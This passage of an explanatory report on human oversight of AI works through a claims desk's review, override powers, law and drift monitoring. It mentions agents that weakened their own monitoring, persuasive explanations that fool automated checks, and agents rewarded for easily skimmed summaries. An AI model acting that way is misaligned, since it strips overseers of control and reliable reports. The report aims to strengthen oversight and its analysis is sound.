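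Professionals also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's everyday work over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in everyday work. Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings, since the second was obviously a test, but the radiologists were able to see most of the cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

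That fits the wider evidence. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless item did not change consistently. Shifts tended to be larger in small studies, so the average shift may be too high, but its direction is clear. If the same holds for payments, a clerk who approves a wrong amount could often have recognised it, so the desk should work on what clerks expect to find as well as what they know.

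Fleck and Mitroff (2007) gave a more hopeful account in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. They argued that people who rarely see a target get into the habit of answering quickly, and that many misses are slips they would correct if they could. Patterson and Kunar let volunteers correct their answers, and the volunteers still relied too much on the aid, so slips can't be the whole explanation. The desk should still hold each approved payment for a few minutes so that a clerk can take back a hasty click, since the delay is short.

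### Replace the checker or change the job

Anthropic's results suggest giving the checking to software. An automated check doesn't tire, and its maker can correct a weakness for every user at once. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with invented cases, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the same check is used everywhere, any remaining weakness affects every user.

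Mitchell and colleagues agree that people who approve agents' actions stop paying attention, but they put much of the blame on how companies build and deploy the agents. The user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, then interrupts to ask for permission. Programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is right because it passes its tests.

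They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and assess agents partly on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which further weakens the next round of review. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened. The claims desk can avoid a small version of it when it uses past payments to correct the AI's confidence scores. It should count a payment as right only if an audit has confirmed it, because a busy clerk may have approved it without checking carefully.

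One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work proceeds. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that a tired person has to read those too, and that a wrong explanation can make a wrong result more convincing. A third objection is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

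Their case is strongest on approval requests and weakest on lasting harm to people's thinking. Some of the evidence for lasting harm is programmers' reports of their own boredom, and some is from a study of brain activity during essay writing, a very different task from checking payments. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also argues that AI agents need more than a person in the loop. It divides oversight into auditing finished work, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it, which at least makes clear that approving single steps is only one way to supervise.

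The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands were reviewing a long series of small requests, nearly all harmless, which is the job Mitchell and colleagues criticise. Anthropic didn't test people under the conditions Mitchell and colleagues recommend, so its study can't show how well people would do under them. Mitchell and colleagues also want software to check whatever doesn't need judgement. An insurer can follow both positions by having software check every arithmetic step and clerks decide fewer, larger questions. It still has to find out which changes to the clerks' work increase the share of errors they catch, and the evidence for the proposed remedies varies a good deal.

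### Fewer requests, each worth reading

When people get too many approval requests, they switch them off. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had turned approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A clerk who can't turn approvals off can get the same result by approving requests without reading them.

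Cutting requests to reviewers also lets more errors through, and Anthropic's two-stage check gives an idea of how many. A fast filter first blocks anything that might be dangerous, and a slower model then reconsiders what the filter blocked. On its own, the filter would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of the 52 real overreaches (about three). Adding the second stage reduces wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17% (about nine). For every 10,000 harmless actions, that means 40 needless interruptions instead of 850.

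Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing a person all the changes together. For example, a clerk could review all of one patient's payments for a course of treatment as a single case. Seeing them side by side makes it easy to spot a duplicate invoice or a sudden change of rate, even though each payment may look fine alone. A batch of 200 unrelated payments would only give the clerk a longer list to skim. The difference between 3% and 39% rejections suggests that people engage more with larger units, but no experiment has yet isolated the effect.

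### Judging first, and seeing the evidence

In the class B arrangement, clerks already work out doubtful payments before they see the AI's figure, and laboratory research supports this order. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* notes that relying on an aid's marks does the most harm when the marks are there from the start, and less when they appear after a first decision. The clerk has to record the amount because an unrecorded first impression is easy to revise without noticing. The record also shows the desk how often clerks give up a right answer for a wrong one.

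The method can't make up for a reviewer who is much less accurate than the AI. In a face-matching test, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that the algorithm alone did better than most people did with its help. The paper suggests sending people only the cases the algorithm is unsure about, or showing its answer after the person's first decision, but the evidence for the second idea is preliminary.

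For drafts that a clerk does see first, the desk can at least put the evidence next to the claim. If the AI proposes $400, the screen should show an image of the invoice line where it found that amount, so the clerk can compare the two numbers without opening anything. A reference to "invoice, page 3" is much weaker. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users have taken the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer is accurate.

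The AI's evidence is more useful to a reviewer than its argument. Anthropic's automated check of an agent's commands receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations because a persuasive one could lead the check to approve a bad command, and in Anthropic's tests the check did worse when it received the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands. Those tests were of software, but a clerk who reads "the customer has already confirmed this amount" may be just as easily persuaded. The reviewer's screen should show the customer's letter first and the AI's reasoning only on request.

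Like a draft, highlighting draws attention to what the AI found and away from anything it overlooked. The clerk therefore needs one or two questions that require reading beyond the marked lines, such as whether the policy excludes any part of the treatment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar questions for high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. Clerks would soon answer a fixed question on every payment without thinking, so the desk should save it for large or unusual payments.

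### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and moving people between kinds of work, including the same work without AI, which also slows the loss of skill over months. The reasoning is sound, since both the falling rate in Anthropic's study and the research on mind wandering suggest that attention declines over time. But neither tested whether a break or a change of task restores it.

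An office also can't take its timetable from those studies. A programmer can answer 50 requests in one session, but 50 payments at ten minutes each take more than eight hours. The desk could start with a cautious limit, such as 90 minutes at a time on one class of case, and then compare the catch rate at the start and end of each stretch. If there is no difference, the limit only adds disruption. No timetable will do much good if managers reward clerks for the number of cases they close.

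### Planting known errors

To measure a catch rate, the desk needs errors it already knows about. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a security officer might never see one, so airport software routinely adds recorded images of them to the X-ray pictures of real bags. This system, called threat image projection, immediately tells the officer whether they found the fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports under EU rules, officers who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

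Officers at the airport in the study found 88% of the fakes. But 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who learn to recognise fakes can score well without being better at finding real weapons. The desk can reduce this problem by planting real AI errors from its audits, with new names and dates, instead of invented ones. Its software also has to stop every planted payment after the review, whatever the clerk decides.

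Planted errors can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters and mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the planted targets, but didn't examine more of the display. Another experiment suggested that the gain came from making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone was not enough.

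In the same research, when all the planted targets were of one kind, students found more real targets of that kind but no more of the other. If the desk plants only wrong amounts, clerks may get better at checking amounts and still miss payments to the wrong person. The planted errors should therefore cover every known type, in rough proportion to the harm each does. The desk also needs audits, because it can't plant a type of error that nobody has thought of.

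The number of false cases to plant depends on their purpose. In the experiment with the 7.6-point gain, one display in four was planted. At that rate, the desk would add 270 false cases to its 810 class B reviews, which would take 45 hours and cost $2,160 a month. With the better AI, reviewers see about 22 real errors a month. With the same gain, they would catch between one and two more of them, saving about $660. Planting at that rate would therefore cost more than it saves in class B, though it might be worthwhile in class C, where an error costs fifty times as much.

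Planting a smaller number of errors is a good-value way to measure the catch rate. Twenty a month cost $160. If clerks catch 17 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. After five months and 85 catches out of 100, the range narrows to between 77% and 91%. That is enough to detect a serious decline, but not to prove that clerks are above the 83% they need. Evans and colleagues, who suggest planted cases as a routine audit for radiologists, also planted normal scans. The desk should likewise plant correct payments to find out how often clerks spoil them.

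Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger in experiments that told people after every display whether they had been right. Most displays contain nothing, so most feedback confirms that "nothing here" was correct, and people come to expect that answer. Becker's students received feedback only on the planted displays. The desk can do the same by telling clerks at once when they have caught or missed a planted error, and not praising ordinary approvals.

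Some experimenters have falsely told people that they missed targets. This reduces misses but increases false alarms, and staff who discovered that the feedback was false would have good reason to distrust all later feedback. More honest methods can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had tried seven remedies, including slower answers and pairs of searchers, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. These bursts also increased false alarms.

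Clerks should know that the desk plants errors, but not which cases contain them. Mitchell and colleagues include planted errors among their remedies, but warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people start to work to score well on the measure. A clerk who fears losing a bonus over a missed planted error will hunt for planted errors. It is better to treat a miss as a sign that the clerk needs a break, different work or more training.

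### A second check with different blind spots

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* explains that a second reviewer brings different skills and more time. But studies disagree on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect. It might not, because two clerks who expect a payment to be right and work from the same screen are likely to miss the same things.

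In Anthropic's experiment, the misses of people and software overlapped more than they would have by chance. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through. The testers would have stopped about 16 of these if their misses had been unrelated to those of the check, but they stopped only 6. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

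The pairing may work better in real use. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, isn't permission to overwrite a shared history. The testers didn't know what the user had meant, but a programmer working on their own project would.

An insurer needs a second check with that kind of separate knowledge. Suppose the desk recalculates all 1,800 payments from the original invoices, a check already suggested as an escalation trigger. With the original AI, 23 errors escape. If the new check catches 61% of all errors, and its misses are unrelated to the clerks' misses, only 9 escape and the desk just meets its budget. If it catches the same number but none of the errors that clerks overlook in escalated payments, 14 escape. The desk can test which case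 is closer to the truth by running the new check on planted errors that clerks have missed.

The order of the checks also matters. If the software removes 61% of the errors before the clerks start, only about one escalated payment in 36 is still wrong, and the clerks will again rarely find an error. The desk should therefore let clerks decide escalated payments first and run the recalculation afterwards, just before the money goes out. Clerks will spend some time on errors the software could have removed, but they will keep finding real mistakes, and each disagreement with the recalculation will give them feedback on a real case.

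## Giving people override rights they can use

A clerk who notices a wrong payment can't prevent it if the screen offers only an "approve" button, if the money has already gone out, or if a manager counts every disagreement as a mistake. So the catch rate depends partly on what reviewers have the power to do.

### Four powers and what each one needs

An override right can be the power to refuse the AI's recommendation, stop an action it has begun, reverse one it has finished, or switch the system off. A person can hold one of these powers without the others. For example, a clerk may be allowed to reject any draft payment but have no way to halt a run of 200 transfers.

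| Power | Example at the claims desk | Who holds it | Time available | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a recommendation | Reject a draft payment of $900 | The clerk with the file | As long as the review takes | The clerk enters another amount |
| Stop an action under way | Halt 200 transfers after the first ten | Any clerk | Minutes | Unsent transfers stay on hold |
| Reverse a finished action | Recall a payment | A named clerk on every shift | Hours | The desk decides the claim again |
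| Switch the system off | End all automatic payments | The duty manager or a deputy | Until the fault does serious harm | Clerks take the urgent cases and the rest wait |

Someone with the right to override the AI has to be on duty whenever the AI is running. If only the head of claims can halt a batch, nobody can halt it while that person is on a plane. The power to stop a batch should be the most widely held, because a needless stop costs little. Suppose each stop costs $80 in staff time, and a justified stop saves 20 customers from a $400 error each, or $8,000. Stopping then breaks even if only one stop in a hundred is justified. Switching the whole system off is far more expensive, so fewer people should hold that power.

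Holders also need enough information to use their override rights. A clerk needs to see the invoice before refusing a payment, and needs a live count of what the AI has done and what remains before stopping a batch. Reversing a fault that affected many customers requires a record of which rule the AI applied to each case. In the earlier example, the AI underpaid 200 physiotherapy claims over ten working days. If every payment record includes the rate table used, someone can find all 200 with one search. Otherwise, someone has to reopen about 900 payments, which takes 150 hours.

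An override control must work without the AI's cooperation. Typing "stop" into a chat window works only if the AI obeys, so a clerk needs a way to freeze the payment queue or suspend the AI's account. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is a good reason to keep stop controls outside the AI's permissions.

A sudden stop can also do damage. If a clerk interrupts an address change halfway, one database may hold the new address and another the old one, and the customer's next letter could go to either. The desk has to define a safe state for each kind of action, such as the old address in every database, and make sure the stop control brings the records to that state.

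Staff should practise using these controls. The lawyer Htin argues in a commentary, *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, that operators need training in how automation fails as well as in how it normally works. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which an automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots didn't monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. The claims desk could hold two unannounced drills a year, timing how long staff take to halt a batch of test payments.

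Switching off the AI is a credible option only if the desk can manage without it for a while, and a manager who hasn't checked this may find out during a crisis that it can't. On an average day the desk receives 400 record changes, 90 payments and 10 possible refusals of cover. Its three reviewers have 18 hours a day between them. Without the AI, they would spend 5 hours on the refusals and have time for 78 payments but no record changes. After a five-day shutdown, 60 payments and 2,000 record changes would be waiting. The reviewers would need 10 hours to clear the payments, and the AI could process the record changes once it was back. The desk can therefore manage for a week, but a shutdown lasting months would need the reserve staff described earlier.

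Finally, people who use these powers in good faith need protection from reprisal, even when they are wrong. A clerk who gets a warning for one needless stop will hesitate before the next, and so will colleagues who hear about it.

### The powers in each class

In class A, reversal matters most, because few record changes reach a clerk and clerks rarely have a recommendation to refuse. The desk should be able to restore an old address with one click, and could let customers do it themselves from the message that confirms the change. Switching off the AI is also easy, because most record changes can wait a few days.

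Class B needs a short delay between the decision and the transfer, because a clerk can cancel a payment far more easily than recover one. With a one-day delay, staff who discovered the physiotherapy fault on the tenth day could have corrected that day's 20 payments before they went out. The other 180 customers would still have needed a further payment, which the insurer can make on its own. Overpayments are harder to reverse, so the desk should hold unusually large payments longest.

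In class C, reversal comes too late for a patient who has already cancelled an operation, so the desk has to rely on refusing and stopping. The clerk already decides before seeing the AI's opinion, and the AI can't overturn a decision to grant cover. Refusal letters could wait until the next morning to give the second clerk time to stop one. If a wrong letter goes out, withdrawing it means phoning the patient and the hospital, because correcting the insurer's record doesn't change what either of them believes.

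### The patient's own route

All four powers belong to staff, who may never learn that a decision was wrong, and the patient often knows first. A refusal letter should therefore include a simple way to request a review by a person and a deadline for the answer. The reviewing clerk should not have made the first decision, should read the original records, and should have the authority to grant cover immediately. For urgent treatment, provisional cover should continue while the patient waits for the answer.

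If 30 patients a month ask and each request takes half an hour, the work takes 15 hours. With the second readings, this keeps the reviewers busy 81% of the time, which they can sustain.

These requests also help measure errors, but they can't show that the desk is within its budget. Class C is allowed 1.2 wrong refusals a year. If reconsideration reveals three, the desk has exceeded that budget, whatever the other files contain. Finding none proves little, because some patients are too ill or discouraged to object. The desk should also separate refusals that were wrong on the evidence it had from those reversed because the patient supplied a new document.

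### The law in December 2026

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, covers most of these powers. Makers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to decide not to use the system in a particular situation. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. They need to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera images, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

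The organisation that uses the system has its own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision sets a minimum time for a decision or mentions reprisals, although "support" could reasonably include enough time and protection from reprisals. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart may show who has authority, but not whether that person has enough time or a working control.

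These duties don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already in service on the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

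An insurer can't assume that its desk is exempt or included. The IAPP explains that for listed uses, this depends on the system's purpose and how people actually use it. It distinguishes routing insurance claims from answering employees' general questions. An insurer should write down its reasoning, and would be unwise to wait until 2027 to give clerks a stop button.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data face stricter conditions. At the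 claims desk, a clerk decides every refusal of cover, but the insurer can rely on this to keep refusals outside Article 22 only if the clerk really makes the decision.

Article 22 still applies as written, but lawmakers are negotiating changes to it in a separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the European Commission's proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, describes a version that keeps the prohibition and clarifies that a company may use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported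 the next day that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before the final talks could start.

The main US federal rules cover the government's own AI. They come from M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which PolicyRisk listed as in force in May 2026. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* explains that AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must provide safeguards for human intervention, offer the people affected remedies or appeals, and pause systems that don't comply, according to the National Law Review. They had a year to document compliance, and JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that they must publicly disclose any waivers. The memorandum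 doesn't bind private insurers, but its combination of appeals and a duty to pause would suit them.

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would go further for health care staff. It would require employers to let professionals override an AI output in a timely manner when they judge it appropriate for the patient. It expressly includes people who make coverage decisions for health plans, so it would apply to an American insurer's class C clerks. Employers could not dismiss, discipline or demote staff for a proper override, or give them a worse schedule or evaluation. Penalties for reprisals would reach $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. Each employer would also need an AI policy committee with at least as many non-managers as managers.

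The bill isn't law. LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), lists only the bill's introduction in October 2025. But the bill's text is a useful model for an insurer's own policy because it treats the threat to a clerk's career as part of the problem.

### Do overrides improve decisions?

The best evidence comes from American bail hearings, and it is discouraging. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it and often did. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

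Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge can lower the misconduct rate just by detaining more people. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen the 80.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges had released but stricter judges would have detained. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Several ways of making the estimate gave similar results.

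On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants who looked alike on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

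Angelova and colleagues cite similar doubts from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires, and most departures from guidelines for a heart rhythm disorder had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

An insurer shouldn't apply the 90% figure to its claims desk. A judge has to predict what someone will do, and nothing in the courtroom can confirm the prediction. A clerk who overrides a payment because the AI read $900 on a $400 invoice is correcting a factual error. Such overrides will probably be right far more often than those based on a feeling that a claim looks suspicious. For refusals of cover, the insurer should expect the accuracy of overrides to fall somewhere between the two, since these decisions involve both documents and medical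 judgement.

### Judging the overrides

You can't tell from an override rate whether reviewers are doing well. The rate may be low because the AI is accurate or because clerks approve whatever they see, the habit described in the previous section, and it may be high because the AI is failing or because clerks are stubborn. If two clerks each review 400 payments and override 40, both have a rate of 10%, but one may be reviewing well and the other badly.

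| | Clerk 1 | Clerk 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| AI wrong, clerk right | 30 | 8 |
| AI right, clerk wrong | 10 | 32 |
| Change in correct payments | +20 | −24 |

To find this out, the desk needs to know the correct result. An expert should decide a random sample of cases again without seeing what the AI or the clerk chose. The sample must include payments where the clerk accepted the AI's figure, or the desk will miss errors that the clerk should have overridden. The desk should also assign files at random, because a clerk who gets all the foreign invoices will have a different record for reasons unrelated to skill.

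Judging reviewers by their overrides also takes more than a month of data. With 540 escalated payments a month, each of the three reviewers sees 180 and, at a 10% rate, overrides 18. If 12 of those 18 overrides are right, the reviewer's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 87%, so a ranking based on one month's figures mostly reflects luck.

Comparing overrides by reason gives useful results sooner, because all three clerks' overrides count towards each reason. Suppose that over several months the clerks give "the customer sent a new document" as the reason for 60 overrides, of which 54 are right, and "the amount looks too high" for another 60, of which 18 are right. The desk should make overrides for the first reason easier and ask for evidence before those for the second take effect. It could also check whether overrides get worse after a publicised fraud, as the bail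 judges' decisions did after an alarming case.

Comparing clerks conflicts with protecting them. The Right to Override Act would prohibit employers from sharing override data on a named professional, or on a group small enough to identify its members, with exceptions such as legal proceedings. In a team of three, almost any breakdown identifies someone. The bill would still allow an employer to review how the AI performs, but it doesn't define "sharing", so it's unclear whether the ban covers internal comparisons. A sensible compromise is for a trainer outside the line of management to see individual results and discuss them with the clerk, while managers see only results grouped by the reason for the override. If a clerk's overrides remain poor after training, a second clerk can confirm them before they take effect, which limits the damage and leaves the first clerk free to object.

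The desk should judge stops differently, by asking whether the clerk had reasonable cause for concern. Stopping is worthwhile even if the clerk is right only one time in a hundred, so most justified stops will look like false alarms to someone who only counts how often the clerk was right.

### How a right becomes empty

A target can cancel an override right even if the policy stays the same. Before the AI improved, the 810 most doubtful payments contained about 58 errors. Suppose a manager who wants consistency tells clerks to disagree with the AI in no more than 3% of cases. The clerks could then correct only 24 payments, so even if they found every error, they would have to let 34 through, at a cost of $13,600. The dashboard would still show people and AI agreeing in 97% of cases.

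Even without a target, a recommendation changes the consequences of disagreeing. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. An earlier version of the paper suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the algorithm if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

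The same incentive can discourage justified overrides. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* presents a theoretical model in which a judge or doctor treats the recommendation as the default and is reluctant to depart from it. A claims clerk has similar reasons to agree with the AI, because a wrong payment counts as the clerk's mistake if the clerk overrode the AI and as the AI's mistake otherwise.

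More scrutiny doesn't necessarily help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. The judges overrode these recommendations less often when the political risk was higher, with little benefit to the public.

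Time pressure is a less obvious obstacle to overriding. If approving a payment takes ten minutes and overriding it takes twenty because of a form, a clerk with a quota of six cases an hour falls one case behind with each override. The desk should count the extra minutes as part of the work and require only a reason and one line of evidence on the form. A clerk who runs out of time should be able to leave the case undecided, in its safe state, instead of approving it.

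People can also take the blame for failures of the system around them. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge". His main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

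The Uber example is less clear-cut than Htin suggests, since the driver had a working brake and was watching a screen. But Uber had also given the driver a monitoring job that people are known to do badly. Htin's example from welfare offices is better. A social worker faces blame for ignoring the data if they override a risk score before a tragedy, or for enforcing bias if they follow a biased score.

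Htin proposes to assess responsibility with the Learned Hand formula, a test from American negligence law. Someone is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

This has the same form as the desk's escalation rule, and it can shift attention from the clerk to the employer. Giving clerks ten more minutes for each of the 200 possible refusals would cost $1,600 a month. If that prevented one wrong refusal every ten months, it would save an average of $2,000 a month. An insurer that declined to give clerks that time could not easily justify blaming one who missed something in a hurry.

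The formula works less well when nobody knows the probability, or when checking is impossible. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys AI to detect patterns in scans that doctors can't see, then asks doctors to verify its findings. The doctors couldn't do that reliably however hard they tried. After any serious error, the insurer should therefore establish what the clerk could see, how long the clerk had and which controls worked before it asks whether the clerk was careless.

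### The case against relying on oversight

Rules that require human oversight can make a flawed AI system easier to defend. When a regulator or a board has doubts about the system, a promise that a person will check every decision can seem to resolve them. If people can't check decisions reliably, the promise protects the organisation better than it protects the public. It also weakens the pressure to fix the AI or not use it, and provides someone to blame later. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

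The evidence supports much of this. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through, and most bail judges made the algorithm's decisions worse. Htin adds that a law requiring people to do something they can't do sets them up to break it.

Supporters of oversight can answer that the AI Act doesn't rely on it alone. Article 14 aims human oversight particularly at risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, so a company can't properly use a reviewer to excuse an inaccurate system. Some people also improve on the algorithm's decisions, as the best tenth of judges did, and their knowledge would be lost if nobody could overrule it. A patient who contests a refusal also needs someone with the authority to change it, even if clerks are on average no more accurate than the AI.

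Htin proposes keeping the requirement and raising the standard. Organisations that use AI would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, and developers would have to show that people can oversee their product. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised risk standard. This puts more of the burden on those who can change the design, but the exemption for developers who follow a standard could bring back the original problem, with completed paperwork replacing a reviewer's signature.

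Measured performance is harder to fake than either. The insurer should approve an AI only if the desk meets its error budgets at the catch rate its reviewers actually achieve. The original class B AI would have failed that test even if reviewers had checked every payment, although they had the right to refuse any recommendation.

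## Tracking quality and acting when the budget is spent

A desk that meets its error budgets in the month its AI passes the test may miss them six months later, even if nobody changes a setting. The invoices, policy rules, AI model and clerks can all change, and each change shows up in a different place.

| What changes | Example | Where it shows first |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A hospital adopts a new invoice layout | Missing fields, unfamiliar files, perhaps more escalations |
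| Model or prompt | The vendor updates the AI overnight | Different answers on the same old files |
| Standards | The policy starts to cover physiotherapy at home | Complaints, and audits by staff who know the new rule |
| Reviewers' attention | Clerks approve more and correct less | A lower catch rate on seeded errors |
| Reviewers' skill | Clerks struggle to price a claim alone | Worse first answers, before they see the AI's figure |

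Hospitals have the same problems. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives two examples. Laboratory values can shift when a hospital buys new instruments, which changes the inputs, and new treatment guidelines can change what the same inputs imply. An AI can then be wrong even though it works exactly as it did when it passed its test.

A changed model is the easiest cause to detect. The desk can keep 200 old payments with known answers and run the AI on them every week. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends such reference cases for AI judges, which are models that grade another AI's work, and warns that a vendor can update a model without changing the product's name. In one audit the paper cites, just rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed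 from 9.3% to 79.0%. If the AI's answers on the 200 payments stay the same while live results get worse, the cause is probably the inputs, the standards or the reviewers.

Software can also compare this month's files with last year's. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system for chest X-rays that combines details of the image files, the AI's predicted probabilities and features of the images into one measure of drift. Such measures are fast because they don't need correct answers, but without those answers they can't show whether accuracy has fallen. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore proposes separate statistical tests for changed data and for worse performance, and notes that the correct answers for the second test are often late, expensive or unavailable.

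### Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths and used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

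The study can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The later patients may therefore have differed from earlier ones in ways the statistical adjustment missed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could be partly because those centres had just had an unusually good period.

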